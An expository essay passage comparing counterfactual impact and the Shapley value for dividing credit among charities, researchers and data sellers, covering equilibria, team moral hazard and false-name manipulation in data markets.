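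Switching from counterfactual impact to the Shapley value changes how expensive it looks to do good. Suppose that saving a life requires a charity to deliver the help, an evaluator to identify the charity, a writer to publicise it and a donor to give \$5,000. The donor's counterfactual impact is one life, but their Shapley value is a quarter of a life, so the apparent price per life rises from \$5,000 to \$20,000. With 100 necessary parties, it would be \$500,000. Sempere acknowledges that the change in price makes comparisons unfair if only some organisations switch, or if one field has many more necessary parties than another.

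Sempere defends the higher price by supposing that each of the four parties spends \$5,000, so saving another life would cost \$20,000. That is right if all four have to spend the money again. But an evaluator's research can guide thousands of donors, and once it exists, another \$5,000 may well save another life.

### Do donors claim too much?

David Manheim accuses effective altruists of this kind of double counting in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*. Donors pay for bednets, but health officials collect the malaria data that show where the nets should go, local partners distribute them, somebody else pays for the distribution, and families have to hang them up and sleep under them. The donors then say they saved a life for \$5,000. Manheim still considers the donations an excellent use of money, but thinks the donors are claiming credit that belongs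 partly to the others.

The complaint is fair if the donors claim sole credit for saving the life, or if the distributors also report it in their own accounts. But "without this \$5,000, one more person would have died" can be true without denying credit to anyone else.

In Manheim's other main example, counterfactual impact gives too little credit rather than too much. Several Western covid vaccines won approval at about the same time, so each seems to have had little counterfactual value. Suppose three teams each had an independent 50 per cent chance of success. Each team's chance of being the only one to succeed was then 12.5 per cent. These chances add up to 37.5 per cent, but the chance that at least one team would succeed was 87.5 per cent. The Shapley value gives each team a third of that, about 29 per cent.

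So counterfactual reasoning leads people to claim too much when they need their partners and too little when their partners could have managed without them. In the discussion below the essay, one reader correctly replied that 12.5 per cent is the right figure for a team that knows the other two will try, but that figure does not measure what the three teams are worth together. Manheim had presented the Shapley value as the right way to think about such cases. After another reader objected that it assigns credit without showing which projects to fund, Manheim agreed that it was the wrong tool for that choice. This concession does not affect the complaint about credit for the bednets.

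### Who is on the list

The axioms determine how credit is divided among the listed contributors, but not who should be listed. Suppose the foundation adds the school district, because none of the three organisations could have achieved anything without its classrooms. The district's Shapley value is 45. Training falls from 40 to 21.7, books from 20 to 13.3 and tutoring from 40 to 20, although nobody has done anything differently. Training and tutoring no longer tie, because the district takes half of what an organisation achieves alone but only a third of what two achieve together, and tutoring achieves more of its value alone. The three organisations' counterfactual impacts stay at 50, 40 and 40.

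Dividing an existing contributor into several has a similar effect. In a hypothetical example from Sempere, an Indian state spends \$60 million to vaccinate 3 million people, and a charity's reminders, which cost \$100,000, bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations, at \$0.40 each. If the government counts as ten bodies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000, at \$2.20 each. Sempere notes that the charity is far more cost-effective than the government in both versions. Still, its credit falls by more than four fifths, although only the way the government is counted has changed. Organisations can exploit this by taking part under several names.

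The null player requirement protects against a padded list only when the added people would have contributed nothing to any group. Sempere considers a job that produces 100 units of value and has three equally qualified applicants. The employer's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.3, including the two who didn't get the job. Neither of those two is a null player, because each would have done the job if the others hadn't applied. If the list includes only the employer and the person hired, they get 50 each.

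There is no neutral way to settle such questions, but a foundation can at least decide who is on the list before it calculates any shares, and explain why. If the shares determine payment, the natural list is probably the organisations whose behaviour the money could influence. That would exclude the unsuccessful applicants and perhaps the district.

### Estimating groups that never existed

Calculating the Shapley value requires every line of the foundation's table, but calculating the counterfactual impacts requires only the total and the three values with one organisation missing. Evaluators can sometimes estimate the effect of removing one programme by looking at a district that lacks it, but they may never find a district that has books but no tutors or trained teachers.

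Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, think this lack of information is a serious problem for charity assessment. Evaluators often divide a programme's past benefits by its costs, or look at what the most recent spending achieved, and assume the next dollar will do about as well. Côté and Steuwer call this "myopic marginalism". It works for bednets, because the next net does about as much good as the last, but fails when benefits come in large steps.

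In Côté and Steuwer's example, a farmer called Mnemosyne has to clear lumps of hardened magma from her land, and it takes two people to lift one. The first worker achieves nothing alone. If Mnemosyne concluded that the next would achieve nothing either, she would never hire anybody. Côté and Steuwer say that she should choose her team by its Shapley value, which divides the credit for a lifted lump equally between two workers. Strictly, she only needs the value function, which gives what each possible team could lift. The Shapley value divides the output afterwards.

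Campaigns against harmful customs raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Families in China bound girls' feet for a thousand years, but the practice ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. While nearly everyone conforms, a family that refuses may ruin its daughter's chances of marriage, so the first refusals do harm. The refusal that reaches the tipping point brings almost all the benefit. A charity whose campaign has not yet reached that point will look ineffective by its past results, even if it is about to do a lot of good.

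Côté and Steuwer argue that the Shapley value is the right measure in principle but of no use here, because nobody knows the tipping point beforehand. It may vary from place to place, and there are few earlier cases to learn from. A water treatment plant also achieves nothing until it is fully funded, but engineers know roughly what it will cost, so lumpiness alone isn't the obstacle.

Their objection applies more strongly to future campaigns than to past ones. Suppose that 100 similar families have already given up a custom. Symmetry and budget balance alone give each family a hundredth of the credit, whatever the tipping point was. Each family's counterfactual impact does depend on the tipping point. It is zero if 60 families would have been enough, and the entire benefit if all 100 were necessary. But a donor deciding whether to fund the next campaign doesn't know whether there will be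 any benefit to divide, and can't find out from a formula for sharing credit.

Côté and Steuwer conclude that evaluators can't rank such campaigns reliably against bednets, and that donors may reasonably support either. They would still look at whether an organisation is well run, open about its work and good at meeting its own goals. They also think rough estimates of Shapley values may be enough to show that some programmes are better than others.

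The number of groups is also an obstacle, since twenty contributors can form about a million groups and thirty can form more than a billion. The usual solution is to average over a random sample of arrival orders. In the reading example, 100 random orders would give the teacher trainers' share with a standard error of about 1.4 passes. The error depends on how much a contributor's marginal contributions vary, not directly on the number of contributors.

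Sampling works well when a computer can calculate the value of any group. A foundation with 30 grantees can't calculate these values. Even with 100 random orders, it would have to estimate what up to 2,900 different groups of grantees would have achieved, and almost none of those groups ever worked without the other grantees. Calculating every grantee's counterfactual impact would take only 30 such estimates.

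## What contributors choose when they maximise their credit

Suppose everyone reports honestly and the foundation knows what each group of contributors would achieve. The contributors know how it calculates credit, and they choose projects, partners and effort to get as much credit as possible. They might then settle into an *equilibrium*, a set of choices where no contributor can get more credit by changing only their own. Contributors in an equilibrium can still achieve far less in total than they could have. This happens in different cases under counterfactual impact than under the Shapley value.

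### Joining an idle partner

Charity A can run its own project, which produces 10 units of value, or join charity B on a project that produces 16 but needs them both. B would otherwise be idle, so the total is higher if A joins.

A will join if it maximises its counterfactual impact. The joint project would produce nothing without A, so A gets credit for all 16, compared with 10 for working alone. The Shapley value splits the 16 equally, since neither charity could produce anything from the joint project alone. If A maximises its Shapley value, it works alone, because its share of the joint project would be only 8, and the total is 10 instead of 16.

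This calculation covers only the joint project and leaves out the 10 that A gives up by joining. Sempere sometimes calculates Shapley values this way. For example, Alice and Bob each get credit for 7.5 when they fund a project together, although either could have produced 10 with the same money. But the bednet examples include what the Gates Foundation would otherwise have done with its money. If A's alternative is included in the same way, A alone is worth 10, B alone is worth 0 and the pair is worth 16. A adds 10 if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 13, and joins. B gets 3.

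With two contributors, the second method always gives the right advice about whether to cooperate:

$$\phi_A = v(\{A\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\})\bigr]$$

Each of the two contributors gets credit for what it could have produced alone plus half of the gain from working together. Both therefore want to cooperate exactly when cooperation raises the total they produce.

But the foundation then has to give A credit for a project that A never ran. Many real systems divide the credit for each project regardless of what the participants gave up. The order of names on a scientific paper, for instance, doesn't reflect what the authors could have done instead. *The evolution of scientific credit* (2026) suggests that common conventions, such as listing authors alphabetically or putting the senior author last, may hinder valuable collaborations.

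### Leaving a poor joint project

Now suppose that A and B can each produce 6 alone, or 10 together on a project that needs both. They should work separately, for a total of 12. The table gives each charity's credit if the foundation looks only at the projects they actually work on.

| What the charities do | Total | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work on the joint project | 10 | 10 each | 5 each |
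| A works alone, B waits for A | 6 | A 6, B 0 | A 6, B 0 |
| Both work alone | 12 | 6 each | 6 each |

Under counterfactual credit, the joint project is an equilibrium, because a charity that left it would see its credit fall from 10 to 6. Working separately is also an equilibrium, because a charity that joined the joint project alone would get nothing. So counterfactual credit doesn't lead the charities into the worse outcome, but neither has a reason to leave once they are there. Under Shapley shares, a charity that leaves the joint project raises its credit from 5 to 6, so the project ends.

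Sempere gives a larger version in which twenty people can each produce 10 alone, for a total of 200, or all join a project worth 100 that fails if anyone is missing. Sempere says that people who maximise their counterfactual impact would all choose the joint project. That is true only if each expects the other nineteen to join, since otherwise they would have more impact working alone.

Counting what the charities could have done instead solved the first problem, but it can bring this one back. Each charity still gets 5 on the joint project. If A leaves while B waits, they produce only 6 between them. Either could have produced 6 without the other, so the Shapley value gives each of them 3, and A therefore stays. It would leave only if it expected B to go back to its own work as well.

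This happens because the second method holds fixed what each smaller group could have done. When a contributor changes plans, only the actual total changes. The Shapley formula gives that total a weight of $1/n$ in everyone's credit, so each of the $n$ contributors gains $1/n$ of any increase. Under counterfactual credit, a contributor gains the whole increase, because what the others would achieve without them doesn't depend on their own choice. Under either rule, the best outcome is always an equilibrium, but there can also be worse equilibria where the total would rise only if several contributors changed their plans together.

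### Choosing projects by Shapley value

Sempere claims that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will also maximise the total value per dollar. The informal proof assumes that people have fixed budgets, which they can divide among projects as they like. It treats each dollar as a separate contributor. Dollars go first to the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar, then to the next highest, until the money runs out.

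A project's Shapley value per dollar changes as the project receives more money. Dollars in the same project are interchangeable, so each gets credit for the average value per dollar, but maximising total value depends on what the next dollar would add. Suppose 400 donors have a dollar each, a vaccination drive produces $20\sqrt{d}$ units of value from $d$ dollars, and cash grants produce 1 unit per dollar.

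| Dollars to vaccination | Dollars to cash grants | Average value per vaccination dollar | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | – | 400 |
| 100 | 300 | 2 | 500 |
| 225 | 175 | 1.33 | 475 |
| 400 | 0 | 1 | 400 |

The total is highest, at 500, when 100 dollars go to vaccination. At that point another dollar would add only about 1 unit, the same as in cash grants. But donors to vaccination have a Shapley value of 2 each, and the rest only 1, so donors keep switching until all 400 dollars are in vaccination. The total is then no higher than if the vaccination drive had never existed. Donors who looked at what their own dollar added would stop at about 100 dollars, so thinking in terms of marginal cost-effectiveness does change the conclusion here, although Sempere says it wouldn't.

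The claim partly holds under the second method of calculation, which credits each donor with 1/400 of any increase in the total. The best split of the money is then an equilibrium. But a donor who knew enough to calculate this credit could look at the total directly instead. A reader made a similar point in the discussion below *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*. The Shapley values add up to the total, so anyone who wants to maximise the sum doesn't need to calculate the individual values.

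Another reader showed how Shapley credit can attract too many contributors. Three groups can each spend 2 on a separate attempt at something worth 8, and each attempt has an independent 50 per cent chance of success. The total expected value after costs is 2 with one or two groups and 1 with three. If all three take part, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. A group that does nothing gets zero, so the third group joins and lowers the total expected value by 1.

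A third reader replied that groups have other uses for their money and should compare their Shapley value with the value of those uses. This reduces the crowding but may not end it. If each group had an alternative worth 0.5 after costs, one of the three would leave, and the other two would stay for a credit of 1 each. The total would then be 2.5, but it would be 3 if only one group stayed.

### Is better counterfactual modelling enough?

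Several of these critics think contributors who reason badly about counterfactuals should learn to do it better. In the poor joint project, A may think that leaving would lose 10 and gain 6. But if B would go back to its own work, A's departure would raise the total from 10 to 12, so A should leave. A needs to predict correctly what B will do, not measure credit differently.

The critics are right about a single decision by someone who can predict how others will respond. They are clearly right when the others have already committed. Suppose Bob has irrevocably given his \$1,000 to the project that he and Alice could fund together. Alice can now add 15 units of value by completing it or 10 by funding something else. If she credited herself with only a Shapley share of 7.5 for completing it, she would choose the worse option. If she treats Bob's gift as fixed, she is the only contributor left,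 and her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact of 15.

Manheim accepts this, and agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that Shapley values are for cases where the other parties' decisions are still "live". But he thinks those decisions usually are live, because large funders deal with one another year after year. His example is the charity evaluator GiveWell, which estimates how much less other funders, such as the Global Fund, give because of its donations, and doesn't count that amount as its own impact. Manheim thinks this treats potential partners as adversaries. Repeated dealings are a good reason to consider how the Global Fund will respond next year, but a weaker reason to use Shapley values, which don't include any prediction of how others will respond.

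Better predictions aren't enough to ensure a good outcome when several people decide at once. If charities A and B can't talk, and each expects the other to stay on their joint project, both stay. Their predictions are already correct, so more accurate ones couldn't improve the outcome.

Manheim describes the opposite failure, in which nobody acts. Suppose each of his three vaccine teams has an even chance of success, and a vaccine is worth three times what one team costs. A team that expects the other two to go ahead counts only its 12.5 per cent chance of being the sole success, which is worth 0.375 times its cost, so it stays out. If all three reason this way, there is no vaccine. The critic replied that the 12.5 per cent is then wrong, because the other teams aren't going ahead. The best plan is for exactly one team to try, since the first team returns 1.5 times its cost and a second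 would add only 0.75 times its cost. Each team can work out from its counterfactual impact that it should go ahead if the others don't, but not which of the three should do so.

The teams could settle this by talking, as the same critic suggested. If they share a goal, they can work out the best combination and agree on who does what. Manheim objects that telling people to model counterfactuals better amounts to telling them to get the right answer, and doesn't explain how they should cooperate. The objection is fair when there are too many parties to meet or they only partly share their goals, but it doesn't show that Shapley values would solve the problem. Using them in this example would result in two teams taking part, each with a share of 1.125 times its cost, when one team would be better.

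### Sharing the output of a team

In most of these examples, contributors have a fixed amount of time or money and decide only where to spend it. If they also decide how hard to work, receiving only part of what their effort adds becomes a problem in itself. Holmström analysed it in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), where he proved that a team that divides its whole output among its members can't get all of them to work as hard as they should. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on the theorem, states the premises in full:

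- The team has at least two members, and each chooses how much effort to make.
- Output depends smoothly on their efforts. More effort always raises it, but at a rate that never increases.
- Each member cares only about pay minus the cost of their own effort, and extra effort never gets cheaper.
- Nobody can observe individual effort, so pay depends only on total output.
- The members' pay adds up to the output exactly, whatever the output turns out to be. The rule may fine some members to pay others.
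- At the best levels of effort, everybody works and the output is worth more than the effort costs.

Under these premises, no sharing rule makes the best levels of effort an equilibrium. At those levels, a little more effort costs each member as much as it adds to output, so a member who slacks off enough to lower output by a small amount $\varepsilon$ saves about $\varepsilon$ in effort. To prevent this, the rule must cut the slacker's pay by at least about $\varepsilon$. But nobody knows who slacked, so the rule must cut the pay of all $n$ members by that much, or at least about $n\varepsilon$ in total. Output has fallen by only $\varepsilon$ and total pay must equal output, so this is impossible with two or more members. The argument also covers rules with sudden jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target.

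Suppose two people produce $e_1 + e_2$ if both take part and nothing otherwise, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their levels of effort. Effort costs each of them $e_i^2/2$. (Output doesn't always rise with effort, since it is zero if either stays away, but the proof only needs small changes around the best levels.) The best level of effort is 1 each, which produces 2 at a total cost of 1, for a surplus of 1.

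Neither contributor can produce anything alone, so the Shapley value gives each of them half the output. Each earns only half a unit for an extra unit of effort, and so stops at an effort of 1/2. Together they produce 1, and subtracting 0.25 for their effort leaves a surplus of 0.75.

If the payer instead gives each of them their full marginal contribution, both earn $e_1 + e_2$, because everything depends on each of them. Each now makes the best effort of 1, and the surplus is 1. But each also receives 2, so the payer spends 4 on output worth 2. The gap between the two rules widens quickly in larger teams of the same kind:

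| Team and rule | Effort of each | Output | Total pay | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, Shapley shares | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Two people, marginal contributions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Ten people, Shapley shares | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Ten people, marginal contributions | 1 | 10 | 100 | 5 |

Under both rules there is also an equilibrium in which everybody stays away, since one person's effort achieves nothing if another is missing.

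### Ways around the theorem

Dropping any of several premises changes the result. For example, if the payer can measure each person's effort, it can pay $e_1$ to one and $e_2$ to the other. Both then work at the best level, and their pay adds up to the output. The Shapley value wouldn't produce these payments even if the payer could measure effort. If one person makes an effort of 1 and the other 0.5, each gets 0.75, because both are equally necessary.

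Partial information about members' efforts may be enough to motivate a team. *How to share it out* (2017) describes a rule that divides all of a team's output, gets everyone to make the efficient effort, and gives a leader with private information a reason to reveal it. The shares are unequal and depend on some statistic about the members' efforts. *Moral Hazard in Teams* argues that making members compete by comparing them with one another is useful only for the information it brings out.

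Another solution is to give some of the output to someone outside the team. In the two-person example, this payer could promise each member 0.75 if output reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. If one member makes an effort of 1, the other does best by matching it, because the effort costs 0.5 and earns 0.75. The payer spends 1.5 and keeps 0.5. Border remarks that, curiously, the team produces more than its members receive under such rules. But if the team produced only 1.9, the payer would keep all of it instead of 0.5, so the payer shouldn't be anyone who could reduce the team's output.

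The theorem also assumes that members are indifferent to risk. Rasmusen (1987) showed that the theorem can fail if they aren't. A team could, for example, respond to low output by fining one member at random and sharing the fine among the others. The shares would still add up to the output, but members who dislike risk would work harder to avoid the lottery.

The theorem is most relevant where shares have to add up to the total, as when partners divide a profit. A foundation that pays for reading results isn't dividing the proceeds of a sale, so its payments don't have to add up to the value of the passes. It could pay marginal contributions at a reduced rate to stay within its budget, but that would weaken the incentive again. In the two-person example, half the marginal contribution equals the Shapley share.

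### When two researchers want the same project

Kleinberg and Oren (2022), in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, model scientists who compete for credit by each choosing one project. Projects differ in importance and difficulty, and scientists who succeed at the same project split the credit equally.

Suppose two researchers can choose between two projects, worth 10 and 4, and anyone who tries either project succeeds. They should take one each, for a total of 14. But if both work on the first project and split the credit equally, each gets 5, and would get only 4 by moving to the second. So both stay on the first, and the total is 10. The Shapley value also divides the credit equally here, since either researcher could have completed the project alone.

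Kleinberg and Oren found that seemingly unfair credit can correct this, for example when a project gets credit out of proportion to its importance. If the scientific community treats the second project as worth 6, a researcher who moves to it gets 6 instead of 5, so the two researchers work on different projects. But if the community treats it as worth more than 20, both would choose it.

The other way is to give one researcher more than an equal share. If a senior researcher gets 7 of the 10 units whenever the two succeed at the same project, the junior gets 3 and does better by taking the second project for 4. Sociologists call the tendency of famous scientists to collect extra credit the Matthew effect, and usually regard it as an injustice. In this example, the unequal split raises the total from 10 to 14, and the two researchers' credits still sum to the total. But the junior researcher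 ends up with 4 and the senior with 10, although they are equally able.

Counterfactual credit would separate the two contributors without favouring either in advance. While both work on the first project, neither makes a difference, so each has a credit of zero and would gain 4 by moving. Once one of them moves, their credits are 10 and 4, which add up to the total. As with the vaccine teams, the rule doesn't determine which one should move.

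Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018), in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, a student project based on this model, point out that such corrections need a central authority to compute them. They studied a correction that doesn't, a "scoop penalty" that researchers suffer when somebody else succeeds at the project they chose. In the example, a penalty of more than a tenth of the project's value is enough to move one researcher to the second project. In simulations with 50 identical researchers and 100 projects, the penalty led to nearly the best allocation. They could not prove that it helps when researchers differ in ability, although it did in their simulations.

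They also considered giving every successful researcher full credit. They think science often works roughly this way, since two groups that publish the same result in the same month don't each lose half the benefit. But full credit removes any reason to avoid a crowded project. Suppose 100 researchers choose among 100 projects, of which 99 are worth 1 each and one is worth 1.01. All of them choose the one worth 1.01, so the total is 1.01 instead of the 100.01 they would produce with one researcher on each project. A small reduction for shared success doesn't solve the problem, because if each researcher gets 90 per cent of the credit when others also succeed, a project worth slightly more than 1.11 will still attract everyone.

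### How far an equilibrium can fall short

Equal division did much better than full credit in these examples, and there is a general reason. Let $W(x)$ be the total value when contributors make the choices $x$, let $W(x_{-i})$ be the total without contributor $i$, and let $u_i(x)$ be that contributor's credit. Carmon and colleagues give two conditions that a credit rule should satisfy:

$$\sum_i u_i(x) \le W(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_i(x) \ge W(x) - W(x_{-i})$$

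The computer scientist Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible total if four conditions hold. The credits add up to no more than the total, and each contributor gets at least their counterfactual impact. Extra contributors never lower the total, and each adds less when more of the others are already at work. Jason Marden and Adam Wierman later studied how to design such credit rules for engineered systems, like sensor networks, where the designer chooses what each component tries to maximise.

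The proof compares an equilibrium with the best plan. Each contributor could switch to their part in the best plan, and would then get at least what that part adds to the others' work. Nobody gains by switching in equilibrium, so each already gets at least that much. Because of diminishing returns, these additions sum to at least the gap between the best total and the equilibrium total, so the equilibrium credits do too. But the credits can't sum to more than the equilibrium total, so the gap is no larger than that total, and the equilibrium achieves at least half of the best total.

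With diminishing returns, the Shapley value meets both conditions. Its credits add up to the total, and each contributor's credit is their average addition, which is at least what they add when they come last. Counterfactual credit also meets both conditions. When credit is divided equally among $n$ identical researchers, the best total can be up to $2 - 1/n$ times the equilibrium total. For two researchers this limit is 1.5, compared with 14/10 = 1.4 in the example. With many researchers, the worst case is one project worth $n$ and many others worth 1. If everyone works on the large project, each gets 1 and has no reason to leave, so the total is $n$ when it could have been $2n - 1$.

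These are worst cases, and typical results may be much better. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović (2013) studied people who divide their effort among several projects, as on question-and-answer websites or in scientific co-authorship. Each project shares out its value roughly in proportion to marginal contributions. They found that the total value at equilibrium was close to the best possible, even when participants were uncertain about one another's abilities. In cases they regard as natural, it reached almost 95 per cent of the best possible total.

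The guarantee no longer holds when contributors need one another. Suppose twenty people could each produce 10 alone but are working on a joint project worth 11 that needs all of them. Each has a counterfactual impact of 11, so nobody leaves, and together they produce 11 instead of 200. Shapley shares of the joint project alone can fail almost as badly, by leading people to work alone when they would produce more together. Suppose one person can produce 10 alone, or 190 on a project that also needs nineteen people who would otherwise be idle. Each person's Shapley share of the project is 9.5, so the first person works alone, and the total is 10 instead of 190.

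The organisations in the school district also need one another, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Their counterfactual impacts add up to 130, but the total is 100, which breaks the first condition. The book supplier's Shapley value is 20, half of what it adds to the work of the other two, which breaks the second.

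## Splitting, copying and merging contributors

Besides choosing how hard to work and on what, as in the examples so far, contributors can often change the list of contributors. By registering as ten separate bodies, the state government in Sempere's vaccination example could have cut the charity's credit by more than four fifths. Game theorists call it *false-name manipulation* when somebody takes part under several identities to raise their total credit. Computer scientists often call it a Sybil attack.

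Most of the recent research is about data markets, in which AI developers pay many sellers for training data. The value $v(S)$ is how much a model improves when a developer trains it on data from the sellers in $S$, and researchers have proposed paying each seller their Shapley value. But a seller can open a second account in minutes and copy a file for free. Whether the seller earns more by doing this depends on how the data in their accounts relate to each other and to everyone else's data.

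### Copies of the same data

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) studies copying under diminishing returns. It assumes that a copy is as good as the original but adds nothing to a group that already has the original or another copy.

Their example has three sellers. One, whom we can call Ana, adds 3 units of value if neither of the others is present, 2 on average if one is, and 1 if both are. If the sellers arrive in random order, each case is equally likely, so her Shapley value is (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2.

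Now Ana submits the same data again under a second name. Only the first of her two accounts to arrive adds anything, and the first of two accounts tends to arrive earlier than a single account would. It comes before both of the other sellers with probability 1/2, between them with probability 1/3, and after both with probability 1/6. Her total is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{7}{3}$$

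The buyer has gained nothing from the copy. The credits still add up to the same total value, so Ana's extra third comes from the other two sellers.

Han and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, copying never lowers a contributor's Shapley total, and each further copy adds no more than the one before. With very many copies, one of them almost certainly arrives first, so the total approaches what the contributor would produce alone, $v(\{i\})$, which is 3 for Ana.

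The Banzhaf value behaves differently because it treats every other account as present with probability one half. Each of Ana's two accounts adds something only when the other is absent, so each gets half of her original credit of 2 and the total stays at 2. With $k$ copies in addition to the original, her total is $(k+1)/2^k$ times her original credit. Leave-one-out credit drops to zero after one copy, since removing either account loses nothing.

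| Extra copies | Shapley total | Banzhaf total | Leave-one-out total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 2.82 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Limit | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Han and colleagues also give an exact test for whether a semivalue resists copying in this setting. For every group size $p$, copying must not increase the total weight on what the contributor adds to groups of $p$ or fewer others. Small groups matter because contributions to them are largest. Han and colleagues use the test to design a "Robust Shapley value", which gives less weight to small groups. It would give Ana 1.5 if she were honest and 1.33 if she made one copy. This removes the reward for copying, but it does so by giving her less than the Shapley value would, even when nobody copies.

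Slightly altering the copies gains the seller little. If an altered copy adds at most $\varepsilon$ to any group that already has another version, the alterations raise the seller's total by at most $\varepsilon$ per account.

A rule that discourages people from copying their own data can still let them lose credit when someone else copies it. If a rival submits Ana's data as their own, Ana's Banzhaf value falls from 2 to 1 and the rival gets 1. Under leave-one-out credit, Ana gets nothing. Punishing duplicates more harshly would not help, because in a market that records only the data and the account names, there is no way to tell whether two accounts with the same data belong to one seller or two.

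### Pieces that need each other

Copying means supplying the same thing twice. A seller can also split a dataset into pieces that are useless without each other, such as English sentences sold under one name and their French translations sold under another.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, prove that no payment rule can meet both of these conditions:

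1. Every account gets exactly its Shapley value, calculated over the accounts as reported.
2. Nobody can ever gain by replacing one account with several.

A contributor can raise its total Shapley value by splitting into two accounts. For example, if contributors A and B produce a value of 1 together and nothing separately, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A then splits into A₁ and A₂, and all three accounts are needed to produce any value, each gets 1/3 by symmetry, so A's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

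One example is enough to prove the theorem because the first condition determines every payment. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out other payment rules, or Shapley values calculated over verified owners.

Splitting does not always pay, even in this example. A's total depends on what the two accounts can do without each other:

| How A takes part | A's Shapley total |
|---|---|
| One account | 1/2 |
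| Two pieces, both necessary | 2/3 |
| Two pieces, each worth 1/2 when combined with B | 1/2 |
| Two copies, either of which is enough | 1/3 |

Copying, which helped Ana, hurts A. The copies can replace each other but nobody can replace B, so B's share goes up to 2/3.

When $n$ contributors are all necessary and one of them splits into $k$ necessary pieces, that contributor's share rises from $1/n$ to $k/(n+k-1)$. This multiplies their credit by

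$$\frac{nk}{n+k-1}$$

One of ten contributors who splits in two gets 1.8 times as much, and one who splits into ten gets 5.3 times as much. If all ten split in two, each again gets a tenth of the total, but the payer has about a million groups to evaluate instead of 1,024. A contributor who stays honest while the other nine split in two gets only 1/19 of the total.

The book supplier in the school district could use the same trick by registering one company for textbooks and another for workbooks, with neither product useful without the other. Books produced 30 extra passes in combination with teacher training and 10 with tutoring. The supplier used to get half of each amount and would now get two thirds, so its credit would rise from 20 passes to 26.7. Tutors would gain nothing by splitting in this way, because they would get a larger share of the 10 passes they add with the books but also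 a larger share of the 10 lost to the overlap between tutoring and training.

### Mergers

Contributors can sometimes gain credit by merging. Suppose a committee of three decides by majority, and a group is worth 1 if it can win a vote and 0 otherwise. If the members join in random order, the second to join always turns a losing group into a winning one, so each member has a Shapley value of 1/3, and any two have 2/3 between them. If two members merge into a bloc with two votes, the bloc always wins and the third member never matters, so the bloc's Shapley value is 1.

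Committees like this are a simple case of weighted voting, in which a group wins if its members' combined weight reaches a quota. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) gives bounds on how much a player can change their voting power by splitting their weight among several names. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (Rey and Rothe, 2013) shows that working out whether splitting or merging would increase voting power is in general computationally very hard. This hardness is weak protection, because it concerns the worst cases in large games, and anyone can do the calculation for a committee of three.

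A payer who blocks one manipulation may leave the other open. *Towards Optimal Prior-Free Permissionless Rebate Mechanisms, with applications to Automated Market Makers* (2023) proves that, for rebates in settings such as cryptocurrency trading, no nontrivial symmetric rule resists both false names and collusion. The paper then concentrates on false names, on the grounds that they are easier to arrange than collusion when people trade under pseudonyms.

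### What the Banzhaf value gives up

Under the Banzhaf value, two contributors who merge get the sum of what they had before, whatever the value function. For example, each committee member has a Banzhaf value of 1/2, and a bloc of two members has a value of 1. A contributor who splits in two also keeps the same total, which is why Ana's first copy left hers unchanged.

However, the Banzhaf value isn't budget-balanced, so the credits may not add up to the value being shared. The three committee members' Banzhaf values add up to 1.5, although the committee is worth only 1. When A splits into two necessary pieces, each of the three accounts gets 1/4. A still has 1/2 in total, but a quarter of the value goes uncredited. Scaling the credits up to add up to 1 gives each account 1/3, so A again gets 2/3 by splitting.

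The protection also covers only splits into two. Splitting into three or more pieces can raise a contributor's Banzhaf total. Suppose a single seller has a dataset worth 1 and divides it between three accounts, so that any two of the parts are enough to provide the full value. Each part makes a difference when exactly one of the other two is present, which has a probability of one half, so the three accounts get 1.5 between them instead of 1. In the example where everyone is necessary, however, splitting into three or more pieces lowers A's total, as Burnat and Davidson show.

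### Making identities expensive

Burnat and Davidson cite the computer scientist John Douceur, who argued in 2002 that a distributed system can't stop people from creating multiple identities without a trusted authority or some scarce resource. If neither is available, a payer can at least make extra identities expensive. When a project called tea.xyz offered rewards for software packages, people flooded registries with them, partly because a new package cost almost nothing to create.

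If each additional identity costs $c$, splitting into $k$ identities is profitable only if the total gain exceeds $c(k-1)$. In the example with A and B, the second identity brings A another 1/6 of the value and the third another 1/12. A would therefore stop at two identities if $c$ were 0.1 of the value, and would not split at all if $c$ were above 1/6.

With more contributors, the cost needed to deter extra identities becomes a large part of an honest contributor's pay. If ten contributors are all necessary, each gets 0.1 of the value, and a contributor who creates a second identity gains about 0.08. A fee of 0.08 per identity would remove most of the temptation. But a payer who can't tell which identities are extra has to charge everyone, which would leave honest contributors with only a fifth of their credit.

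### Grouping related submissions

Burnat and Davidson's main proposal is to calculate credit over groups of related data instead of accounts. They call the results *quotient semivalues*. The procedure has four steps:

1. Link any two submitted items that appear to be versions of the same thing, using evidence such as matching files, close similarity or a shared source.
2. Treat each set of linked items as one contributor, and replace exact copies with a single representative.
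3. Calculate the Shapley value, or another semivalue, of each set.
4. Divide each set's credit among the accounts that supplied it.

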